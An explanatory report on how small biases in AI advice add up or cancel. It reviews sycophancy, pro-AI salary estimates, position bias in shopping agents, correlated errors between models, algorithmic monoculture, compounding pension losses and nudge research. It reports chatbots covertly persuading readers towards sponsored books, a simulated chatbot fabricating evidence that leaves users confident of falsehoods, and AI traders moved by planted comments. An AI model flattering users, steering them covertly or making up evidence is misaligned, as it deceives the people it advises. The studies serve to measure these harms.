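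Researchers found a bias in favour of AI itself in every model they tested for it. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five suggestions on several kinds of decision. An AI-related option appeared in 41% of the lists about investments, 61% of the lists about careers and nearly all of the lists about what to study.

Nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists, so these figures alone don't prove a bias. Salaries are a better test because official records show actual pay. Trabelsi and colleagues paired American jobs that matched on occupation, state, industry and wage level, with an AI-related title on only one job in each pair. When they swapped the titles and kept everything else the same, the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

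For a student comparing a $100,000 job with an equivalent job in AI, that would mean an estimate of about $110,000 when the true figure is nearer $103,000. Few people would notice the error. But the models had no web access and little or no extended reasoning, so a chatbot that looks up salaries might do better.

### Shopping and advertising

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test how AI agents choose. The shop displayed eight products in two rows, and the researchers randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models preferred the top row. The published estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling a model to ignore position didn't significantly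 reduce the effect.

Real shops don't shuffle their pages for each customer, so this preference would favour whichever sellers appear in the top row. Brand also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. These models are now old, and their preferences can change quickly. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row, but the official release preferred the top.

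All three agents avoided products the shop had labelled as sponsored. A chatbot whose operator sells advertising could behave differently. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that users could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Some used a search page, and others used one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed no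 bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

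Showing sponsored books first had little effect, as people picked them at a rate close to the 20% expected from random choice. Persuasion tripled the rate, and a warning with "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce it.

The chatbots promoted these books because the researchers had instructed them to, so the experiment measures what a sponsor could achieve, not how ChatGPT's ads affect its answers. It is also unclear how much the readers lost. Readers persuaded by a chatbot were as willing as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5 more people in every 100 took the dollar.

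Users may have a simple defence against sponsorship bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request written for the study, about 30 tokens (some twenty words) long, removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all 12 models tested, except for harmful products. But people have to suspect a bias to think of adding such a request, and only 22% of the people Salvi's chatbots openly tried to persuade reported noticing one.

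### Where the biases come from

Some biases come from models' training text. Companies publish a lot of material about why people need their products, and models can repeat it even when no sponsor has paid for that. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough* describes an expert evaluation of AI answers to 900 questions about online security. The models recommended security products too readily and overstated what the technology could do. For example, a woman whose partner monitors her phone might be told to install a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but doesn't stop her partner from picking up the phone and reading it.

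Users' ratings can also introduce bias, because companies train models partly on the answers people prefer. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Users who rate a conversation as soon as it ends haven't yet seen the results of acting on the advice, such as how a partner reacts to a message.

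Training doesn't necessarily pass on all of this preference. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which is software that scores possible answers during training so that people don't have to rate each one. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, selecting the highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

Companies have mixed incentives to fix these biases. A chatbot that agrees with its users may keep more of them, and one that steers them towards sponsored products could earn more from advertisers. But a reputation for flattery or hidden advertising could drive users away. Anthropic chose to train against sycophancy even though users tend to like it.

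Even with better training data and incentives, a model would still have only the user's account. A man who writes that his wife overreacted has probably left out some of her reasons. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Much the same happens when a patient asks only about stress or an investor calls himself cautious. The user's view of the problem shapes the answer, which seems to come from an independent source.

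### Compared with the advice that AI replaces

Friends also hear one side of the story, and most of them want to be kind. The crowdsourced human answers in Cheng's study came largely from strangers, who risked nothing by being blunt. The human advisers in Maier's donation experiment, who affirmed people's plans about half as often as the AI did, were strangers too. These studies show that chatbots are more agreeable than strangers, but they may not be much more agreeable than friends. Friends do have some advantages, such as knowing the other person in a dispute and remembering how the last dispute ended.

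The trial by Bean and colleagues directly compared chatbots with web search and people's own knowledge for health questions. The chatbots were no better for deciding what to do and worse for working out what was wrong. A doctor can examine patients and ask about details they left out, so a chatbot is probably a poor substitute for an appointment they could easily get. But doctors also make mistakes, and an 8.9% rate of potentially severe harm means little unless we know how often doctors would make comparable errors on the same cases.

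A financial adviser who earns commission has a reason to recommend expensive products, whereas a chatbot without sponsors does not. If chatbots start earning commission, their bias could be harder to notice than the adviser's. A client can ask how her adviser gets paid and then see another one, but most of the people whom Salvi's chatbots steered didn't realise there was anything to ask about. A popular model's bias also reaches millions of people, while an adviser's reaches only his own clients.

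Biased advice can still help the many people who would otherwise have no adviser. Anthropic found users who said they turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and few people in the UK receive financial advice. Suppose a saver has £20,000 in an account that pays 1%, and the best available account pays 4%. If a chatbot steers her to a sponsor's account that pays 3.7%, the bias costs her £60 a year, but she still earns £540 more than if she had done nothing.

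In personal disputes, no advice may sometimes be better than AI advice. A man who is angry with his brother might calm down overnight and apologise in the morning, unless he has spent the evening reading chatbot replies that support his side.

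## When do small biases add up, and when do they cancel?

A small bias adds up when it pushes many choices in the same direction, and it does the most harm where losses compound, as they do with investment fees. Random errors largely cancel in a total, though they still hurt the people who get them. If random errors are typically ten times as large as the bias, the bias becomes the larger part of the total error after about 100 consultations. Bias in a user's beliefs usually levels off, unless the advice keeps going further than what the user already thinks.

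### How bias overtakes noise

Suppose a shopper asks an AI for advice on a series of purchases. Compared with perfect advice, each answer randomly costs or saves her about £10. The AI also tends to recommend products that cost £1 too much. Let *s* be the typical size of the random error (its standard deviation), *b* the bias and *n* the number of consultations.

The bias adds £1 every time, so it comes to *nb* in total. The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add up (the variance is the square of the standard deviation), so the total has a variance of *ns*² and a typical size of *s*√*n*. The bias is the larger of the two when

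nb > s√n, which means n > (s/b)²

With *s* = 10 and *b* = 1, that happens after 100 consultations.

| Consultations | Total bias | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £10 |
| 25 | £25 | £50 |
| 100 | £100 | £100 |
| 10,000 | £10,000 | £1,000 |

An average ChatGPT user makes 50 to 80 consultations a year, so she would reach 100 within two years. But 100 is enough only if every answer changes what she buys. If only 10 in 100 do, the total bias falls to a tenth, while the noise falls only to about a third, because it grows with the square root of the number of changed decisions. She would then need about 1,000 consultations, which would take her 12 to 20 years at today's rate, though all ChatGPT users together make that many in under a second.

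A bias can dominate the total error across many decisions and still be trivial in each one. If AI advice had a bias of 1p per purchase and random errors of about £10 per purchase, the bias would overtake the random errors in the total after about a million purchases.

Noise can also do more harm than bias. Both too much and too little of a medicine are bad, and one patient's overdose doesn't make up for another's underdose. If harm grows with the square of the error, the average harm is proportional to *b*² + *s*². With the shopper's numbers that is 1 + 100, so noise would cause 99% of the harm. For example, two people in the trial by Bean and colleagues described the same brain bleed and got opposite advice, and their errors cancel only when averaged.

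### When everyone asks the same model

The square-root rule assumes that errors are independent. People who put the same question to the same model often get the same mistake, so their errors are correlated. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the average error adds up *n* individual variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of *rs*², then divides by *n*²:

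variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As more people ask, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but the correlation *r* stays the same. Suppose a million people ask, and the error for each is typically £10. If the errors are independent, the average error is typically 1p. With a correlation of 0.01 it is £1, and with 0.25 it is £5.

A shared error differs from a bias in that it may go in the opposite direction on the next question. A model might overrate one vacuum cleaner and underrate one dishwasher, and for someone who buys many things over the years, these errors can roughly cancel. A worker who chooses a pension fund once has no later errors to offset the first, and neither do the thousands of others who asked about the same fund.

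In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for AI traders and measure the variance that averaging does not remove. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and subtracted the part of each trade that was a response to the gap between price and true value. The rest of the trade had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models would not bring it below 0.010. This remainder was more correlated between more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference to the correlation.

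### Do different models make different mistakes?

Rival chatbots make many of the same mistakes, so competition between AI companies does less to keep *r* low across the population than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they had different developers. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

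*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models like these could never raise that above about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.391). Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But that can't be the main explanation for the low figure, because the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent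 judges on another task where the correct answers were fixed.

Choosing models from different families reduces shared mistakes less than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. This is because joint mistakes depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% of them even with no correlation.

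Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same maths problems. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%.

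The evidence from forecasting is less convincing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 yes-or-no questions. But each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A better sign of shared bias in the same data is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

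Spiro also looked for signs that these biases had spread to the people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, after ChatGPT came out. The test found no detectable effect, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are much more accurate than the models were, so they had little reason to copy the models.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. Nobody has measured *r* for advice on whether to leave a job or confront a sister. Models' answers could vary more on such questions, or they could be even more alike if the models all tend to side with the user.

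### The monoculture argument

*Algorithmic monoculture* is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that one failure could affect them all, as one blight can destroy a whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average when nothing unusual happens, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each of the people it replaces.

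In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking that an algorithm supplies to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate recruiters, the second firm often gets its own recruiter's first choice, who was chosen independently and is on average a better candidate than the algorithm's second choice.

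Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters but leaves the two firms with worse hires in total if both use it. Both firms would still use it, because each is better off with the algorithm whatever the other does. This happens only when the algorithm is slightly more accurate than the recruiters. If its ranking were nearly perfect, the firms would make better hires in total by sharing it.

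The loss from firms screening applicants in the same way may be modest. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms can screen applicants by their CVs or by their letters, which are equally informative. If the firms look at different documents, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive, compared with 69% if both look at the same one.

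AI models may also be bad at avoiding each other's choices. Ballestero and colleagues asked models and people to name things, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner. Pairs of people matched 4% of the time, while models paired with copies of themselves matched 27% of the time. Pairs of different models matched less often than that, but still more often than people.

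*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg), shows that in a more general version of the hiring model, firms that each choose their own source of advice always end up with at least half of the best achievable total. They describe this as reassuring, although losing half would be a lot. The guarantee requires every source to be more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can be systematically biased against better candidates, the loss has no fixed limit.

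The argument applies to advice about things that only some people can have, such as jobs, flats and tables at a popular restaurant. It doesn't apply to recipes or index funds, because one person's use of them doesn't prevent another's. For most questions about health and daily life, then, a more accurate shared model gives better results on average, although there is still a risk that everyone makes the same mistake at once.

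The market simulation by Ross and colleagues shows biases both cancelling and adding up. When AI traders could see an asset's true value, having more of them kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then showed every trader the same comments saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. The pricing error rose steeply in markets with many AI traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were AI. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

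### Losses that compound

So far, each error has done the same harm whenever it occurred, but some errors do more harm the longer they last. Suppose a worker saves £3,000 a year for 40 years and ends up with about £362,000 at a yearly return of 5%. If an AI's advice leads her to a fund that returns 4.75% after charges, she ends up with about £341,000, or 6% less.

Doubling the time from 20 to 40 years makes the gap roughly eight times as large, from about £2,600 to about £21,400. If she had invested a lump sum at the start, she would end up with 9% less, because all the money would have been in the worse fund for the full 40 years.

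A person who loses £21,400 through one biased consultation would have to make 21,400 purchases, each overpriced by £1, to lose as much in small amounts. At one purchase a day, that would take 58 years. The number of consultations is therefore a poor guide to where bias costs people the most.

Such mistakes are also easy to cause. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two providers of a fund that tracked the same index. One provider would always leave them with more money, but its mix of fees made this hard to see. Compared with no advice, a chatbot instructed to promote the better provider raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points, while one instructed to promote the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points. The gains from good advice compound in the same way, so a single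 conversation with a chatbot that moves savers out of expensive funds could benefit them greatly.

### Beliefs that level off or drift

Biases in beliefs don't add up the way amounts of money do. Suppose a student wants to know what jobs in AI pay, and let *x* be the percentage by which her estimate exceeds the truth. Each time she consults an AI, she moves a fraction *w* of the way from her current estimate to the AI's. The examples below use *w* = 0.4, the typical weight people gave to advice in the experiments described earlier.

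If the AI's figures are always too high by a fixed amount *b*, a user's error rises towards *b* but not beyond it. With a bias of 10%, her estimate is 4% too high after one consultation, 6.4% after two and 9.2% after five. Another thousand consultations would add less than one percentage point, because her estimate is already close to the AI's figure.

Reality may also correct her. Suppose that between consultations, job adverts and friends' payslips pull her a fraction *k* of the way back to the truth. Her estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

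w(b − x) = kx, so x = wb/(w + k)

With *k* = 0.1, she ends up 8% too high. If reality influences her as strongly as the advice does, she ends up 5% too high, which is half the AI's bias.

The third case is a sycophantic AI with no fixed view, which always gives a figure slightly above what she currently believes. If the figure is always one percentage point higher, each consultation raises her belief by *w* × 1 = 0.4 points, and the drift does not level off.

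| Consultations | Fixed lean of 10% | Fixed lean of 10%, with correction (k = 0.1) | Always one point beyond her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 40.0% |

For the first 20 consultations, the sycophantic AI looks like the safest of the three. Correction from reality would limit even this drift to *w*/*k* points, which is 4 points if *k* is 0.1 but 40 if *k* is 0.01. So drift should be most dangerous on questions where that correction is rare, such as whether a relative secretly despises you.

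These are toy models. Real people would probably give less weight to an AI whose figures became absurd, or to the same advice the tenth time they heard it. An AI that only agrees with her would leave *x* unchanged, though it might make her more certain.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a sycophantic chatbot can make a user certain of a false claim. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and updates her beliefs perfectly rationally on the chatbot's reply. The sycophantic chatbot replies with whichever piece of evidence best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. When the chatbot always did this, half of the simulated users became at least 99% confident of the false claim at some point.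 Chatbots that made up evidence at random misled users less often. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to facts, or warning the user about sycophancy, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The simulation contains no human data, but it shows a kind of error that averages hide. The sycophantic chatbot is not biased towards either claim, yet some users become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood. The average belief across all users can therefore stay near 50%, where it started, while half of them are badly wrong.

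An AI's bias may also change as new versions are trained. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which users can explain their preferences to an AI, which takes effort, or accept its standard output. People with common tastes accept the standard output, while people with unusual tastes explain more or do the task themselves. This effort offsets only part of the AI's bias. If developers train the next AI on what users produced with the last one, the output can become less varied with each generation.

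### Rare failures

Serious failures don't cancel, because a good answer on Tuesday doesn't undo a dangerous one on Monday. If each message has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that all of *n* messages are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful message is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is why a failure rate of 0.09% per message in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues would have affected 0.96% of participants without the safety filter. The formula gives 0.96% for about 11 messages per person.

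An average ChatGPT user sends about 240 messages a year asking for practical guidance. At the same failure rate, 19% of users would get at least one potentially harmful reply in a year, and 66% would within five years. Across 1.2 billion users, that is about 260 million such replies a year. The true numbers are probably lower, because people in the trial were discussing personal problems with an older model, while many ordinary questions are about low-stakes matters such as dinner. If failures cluster in a few long conversations, they affect fewer people, but the total number of potentially harmful replies stays the same.

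### Do tiny harms to many people matter?

In the 1980s, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described what he called the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person in it. This happens because many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, mothers under 30 had a low individual risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome but accounted for about half of the cases, because they had so many more babies.

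Small biases in AI advice can add up to a larger loss than rare, serious errors. Suppose a million people ask an AI about pension funds. It gives 500 of them terrible advice that costs each person £10,000, or £5 million in total. Slightly biased advice leads each of the others to pay £50 too much, which comes to about £50 million. Finding and correcting all 500 terrible answers would remove only about a tenth of the total loss.

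The analogy is weak in one respect, because Rose's main examples involve a small change in each person's chance of something grave, such as a heart attack. Slightly lower blood pressure across a country therefore saves lives, whereas taking £50 from each of a million savers may not ruin anyone. Losing £10,000 can hurt a poor household far more than 200 times as much as losing £50. The conclusion also depends on how many people received the terrible advice. If 10,000 had, they would have suffered two thirds of the total loss.

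Measures that affect everyone also burden everyone slightly. A warning that takes two seconds to read, shown in a billion consultations a week, would take about 63 years of people's time every week.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if its effects are too small to notice. He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to turn a switch a thousand times on one victim. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer exactly as much as before. It seems absurd to say the torturers no longer do wrong, so Parfit concluded that we should judge what people do together as well as each act alone.

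Philosophers disagree about why the torturers act wrongly. Shelly Kagan argued that if a thousand presses cause agony, some of them must make a noticeable difference, so a torturer who doesn't know which presses do should count the expected harm of each one. Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such press, because "in more pain" is vague in the way "bald" is, and nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald. If Nefsky is right, expected harm alone cannot explain what each torturer does wrong.

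This dispute matters less for AI advice than it might seem. Parfit's puzzle arises because a thousand people each contribute to the harm, whereas a single company sets a model's behaviour for everyone who uses it. The company is more like a bank clerk who takes a penny from each of a million accounts, whom we can blame for stealing £10,000.

A harder objection is that each of Parfit's victims ends up in agony, whereas each saver ends up £50 poorer. T. M. Scanlon describes a technician trapped in a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people think we should rescue him however many are watching, which suggests that small losses to many people don't always add up to something worse than a large loss to one. Parfit's argument therefore applies best when many small biases fall on the same person,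 for example when one assistant gives someone slightly bad advice on savings, insurance and borrowing over several decades.

### What makes biases cancel

Consulting several sources cancels only the errors they don't share. Some evidence suggests this helps even when all the sources are AI models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models estimated from photographs how many plastic disks were in a jar. After discussion, groups of three gave more accurate answers than the average of their first estimates. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AIs became more accurate in most cases, even when the AIs disagreed. When five AIs split almost evenly, the advice made no significant difference.

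Forming a view before asking the AI may also help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI's advice with collecting human and AI judgements separately and then combining them. Combining separate judgements was generally more accurate, because people shown the advice could not always tell when it was wrong. But if the AI is much more accurate than the person, accepting its advice can work better.

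Friends, books and websites probably err more independently than chatbots do, so replacing them with one model would raise *r*. But they share some biases too. Spiro found that before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters guessed too high or too low on much the same topics as the models later did. The comparison covers only five topics, but it is consistent with models having learned some of their biases from people. Where they did, asking a chatbot instead of a friend changes the bias less than one would expect.

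Biases can also cancel because they point in opposite directions. If one chatbot leans towards shares and a rival leans equally towards cash, the total amount invested in shares may be about right, provided the two have similar numbers of users. If the first handles 70% of consultations, 40% of its lean remains in the total. Even when the total is right, each saver still has the wrong portfolio. Opposite biases help more when they affect the same person's decisions, as when an AI that recommends saving slightly too much advises someone who tends to spend too much.

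Feedback limits bias, as the student's case shows, but people need a lot of it to notice a small bias. To detect a bias of £1 among random errors of £10 with reasonable confidence, a shopper would need to know the outcomes of about 400 purchases. Someone choosing a pension fund gets one outcome, decades later. A company could collect 400 outcomes very quickly if it tracked how its users' decisions turned out after they closed the app.

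Finally, many biases do little damage because the choice hardly matters. Close to the best option, the loss often grows with the square of the error, so a bias one tenth as large does a hundredth of the harm. If the ideal pension contribution for someone is 10% of her pay, paying in 9.9% is almost as good. Fees are an exception, since every extra pound charged is a pound lost. But a choice that hardly matters to the buyer can matter a lot to someone else. If a popular chatbot always prefers one of two equally good watches, its users lose nothing, but the company that makes the other watch could go out of business.

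## What do nudges and recommender systems show about small influences at scale?

Governments and social media companies have tested small influences on millions of people. A typical government nudge changes what one or two people in a hundred do. Automatic enrolment in a pension changes far more decisions at first, but about three quarters of the extra saving disappears once researchers count job changes and withdrawals. Rearranging social media feeds for up to six months has changed political attitudes slightly or not at all. These results are a reason to discount early estimates of AI's influence, although AI advice has features that could make it stronger than a nudge.

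### Defaults, order and reminders

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them or altering prices much. A default works partly because people put off changing it and partly because some take it as a recommendation. Order matters because people often look at only the first few items. Reminders help people who meant to do something but forgot.

An AI assistant can use defaults, ordering and reminders in one conversation. It might fill in a pension contribution of 5%, list one provider's funds first and raise the subject again in March if the user has done nothing.

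### How large is the average nudge?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of Cohen's *d* = 0.43, which means the averages of the nudged and non-nudged groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 67% of nudged people score above the average for people who weren't nudged, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

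Published results may overstate how well nudges work, because studies that find no effect often go unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fitted best. This reduced the average effect to 0.04.

| Nudges | Published average (*d*) | Corrected for missing results | Corrected, using only the most precise result from each study |
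|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as what other people do | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Any kind, about health | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Any kind, about food | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Any kind, about finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's title claims more than some of these numbers support. For all nudges together, "no effect" and "some effect" explain the data about equally well, and the most precise results favour "some effect" by about 3 to 1. The evidence against an average effect is much stronger for nudges that provide information and for nudges in finance. It is inconclusive for nudges that change how a choice is structured, so these results weaken the case for defaults less than the case for giving people information.

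Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that a single average is nearly meaningless for such a mixed collection. By its calculation, under the same model that gives an average of 0.04, the true effects of different nudges vary with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some nudges could work well and others backfire.

It also questions how the models arrive at an average near zero. About 91% of the published results are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that many negative results went unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. That would produce similar published data with far fewer missing studies, and the data alone can't show which account is right.

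Replication Index calculates that nudges with a positive true effect have an average *d* of 0.26, even in the model used by Maier and colleagues. But that figure would be almost as high if nudges did nothing on average. The upper half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.3 gives 0.24. An agency that can't tell beforehand which nudges work will get the average effect of all nudges, unless it tests several and keeps the best.

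The largest effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their main dish, so the amounts they ate varied little, and dividing by that small variation inflated *d*. For calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.80. That is still large, but some people would not call serving bigger portions a nudge.

Newer reviews of narrower topics also found no average effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages that tell people how others behave, and their small effect on health disappeared after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the climate. These reviews support the 2022 reanalysis but are only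 partly independent of it. The first uses the same statistical method and the second shares an author with it, so a flaw in the method could affect all three.

### Trials with no missing results

A better way to deal with missing results is to use a complete set of trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses one from two American "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for government agencies. The units recorded every trial, whether or not the nudge worked. The paper compares 126 of their randomised trials, involving 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Some details in the table come from an earlier version (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020).

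| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to people without the nudge | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median of the smallest effects the trials could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The last row explains much of the first. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, a trial with a few hundred people will usually find no significant effect. When it does find one, the estimate will be far too high, because only a large overestimate would be statistically significant. In the 2020 version, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers publish only about one in ten trials with no significant result. In the final version, they attribute about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points to selective publication.

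Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The academic trials more often used face-to-face contact, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. So effects shrink outside academia partly because agencies use weaker versions of an idea, which are cheaper or easier to get approved. The 1.4 figure also leaves out defaults, because the units had almost no chance to test them.

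An effect of 1.4 points still adds up when extending a nudge to another person costs almost nothing. In a city of a million people, it would mean 14,000 more people getting a vaccination or paying a fine on time. The median forecast of the nudge units' results was higher, at 4 points, while forecasters who worked on nudges for a living predicted 1.95.

The working figure used earlier for AI, that 10 in 100 consultations change a decision, relies on laboratory measurements of how far people follow advice, and it happens to be close to the 8.7 points in academic journals. If it shrank by the same proportion as the nudge effects did, fewer than 2 in 100 consultations would change a decision, or about one decision a year for the average ChatGPT user. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, since someone who asks for advice is more likely to use it than someone who opens a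 letter from the city. Still, the nudge results make the lower part of the 0 to 20 range easier to believe than the upper part.

### Pension defaults

Defaults are the nudge with the best evidence of a large effect, and researchers have followed them longest in workplace pensions. In *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) review 25 years of their own studies of American plans. Employees have to sign up for an *opt-in* plan, whereas with *automatic enrolment* the employer signs them up and they can leave at any time. When one large company switched to automatic enrolment, participation among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months rose from 37% to 86%. Nearly two thirds of those enrolled this way had changed neither the contribution nor the fund.

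The number chosen as the default also matters. At another company, when the default contribution was 3% of pay, 28% of employees contributed exactly 3% and 24% contributed 6%. After the company raised the default to 6%, 4% contributed 3% and 49% contributed 6%. A default can therefore reduce saving as well as increase it, because some people who would have chosen a higher rate keep the default.

Much of the power of defaults comes from procrastination. One employer required new staff to state by a deadline how much they wanted to save, with no default, but later let people sign up in their own time. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher with the deadline, and the opt-in group took two and a half years to catch up. This suggests that an AI assistant could get many people saving by asking them for a figure and a date, without choosing the figure for them.

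People do reject defaults that are too demanding. Beshears, Guo and colleagues found in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* that only 25% of employees were still at the 12% default a year after joining.

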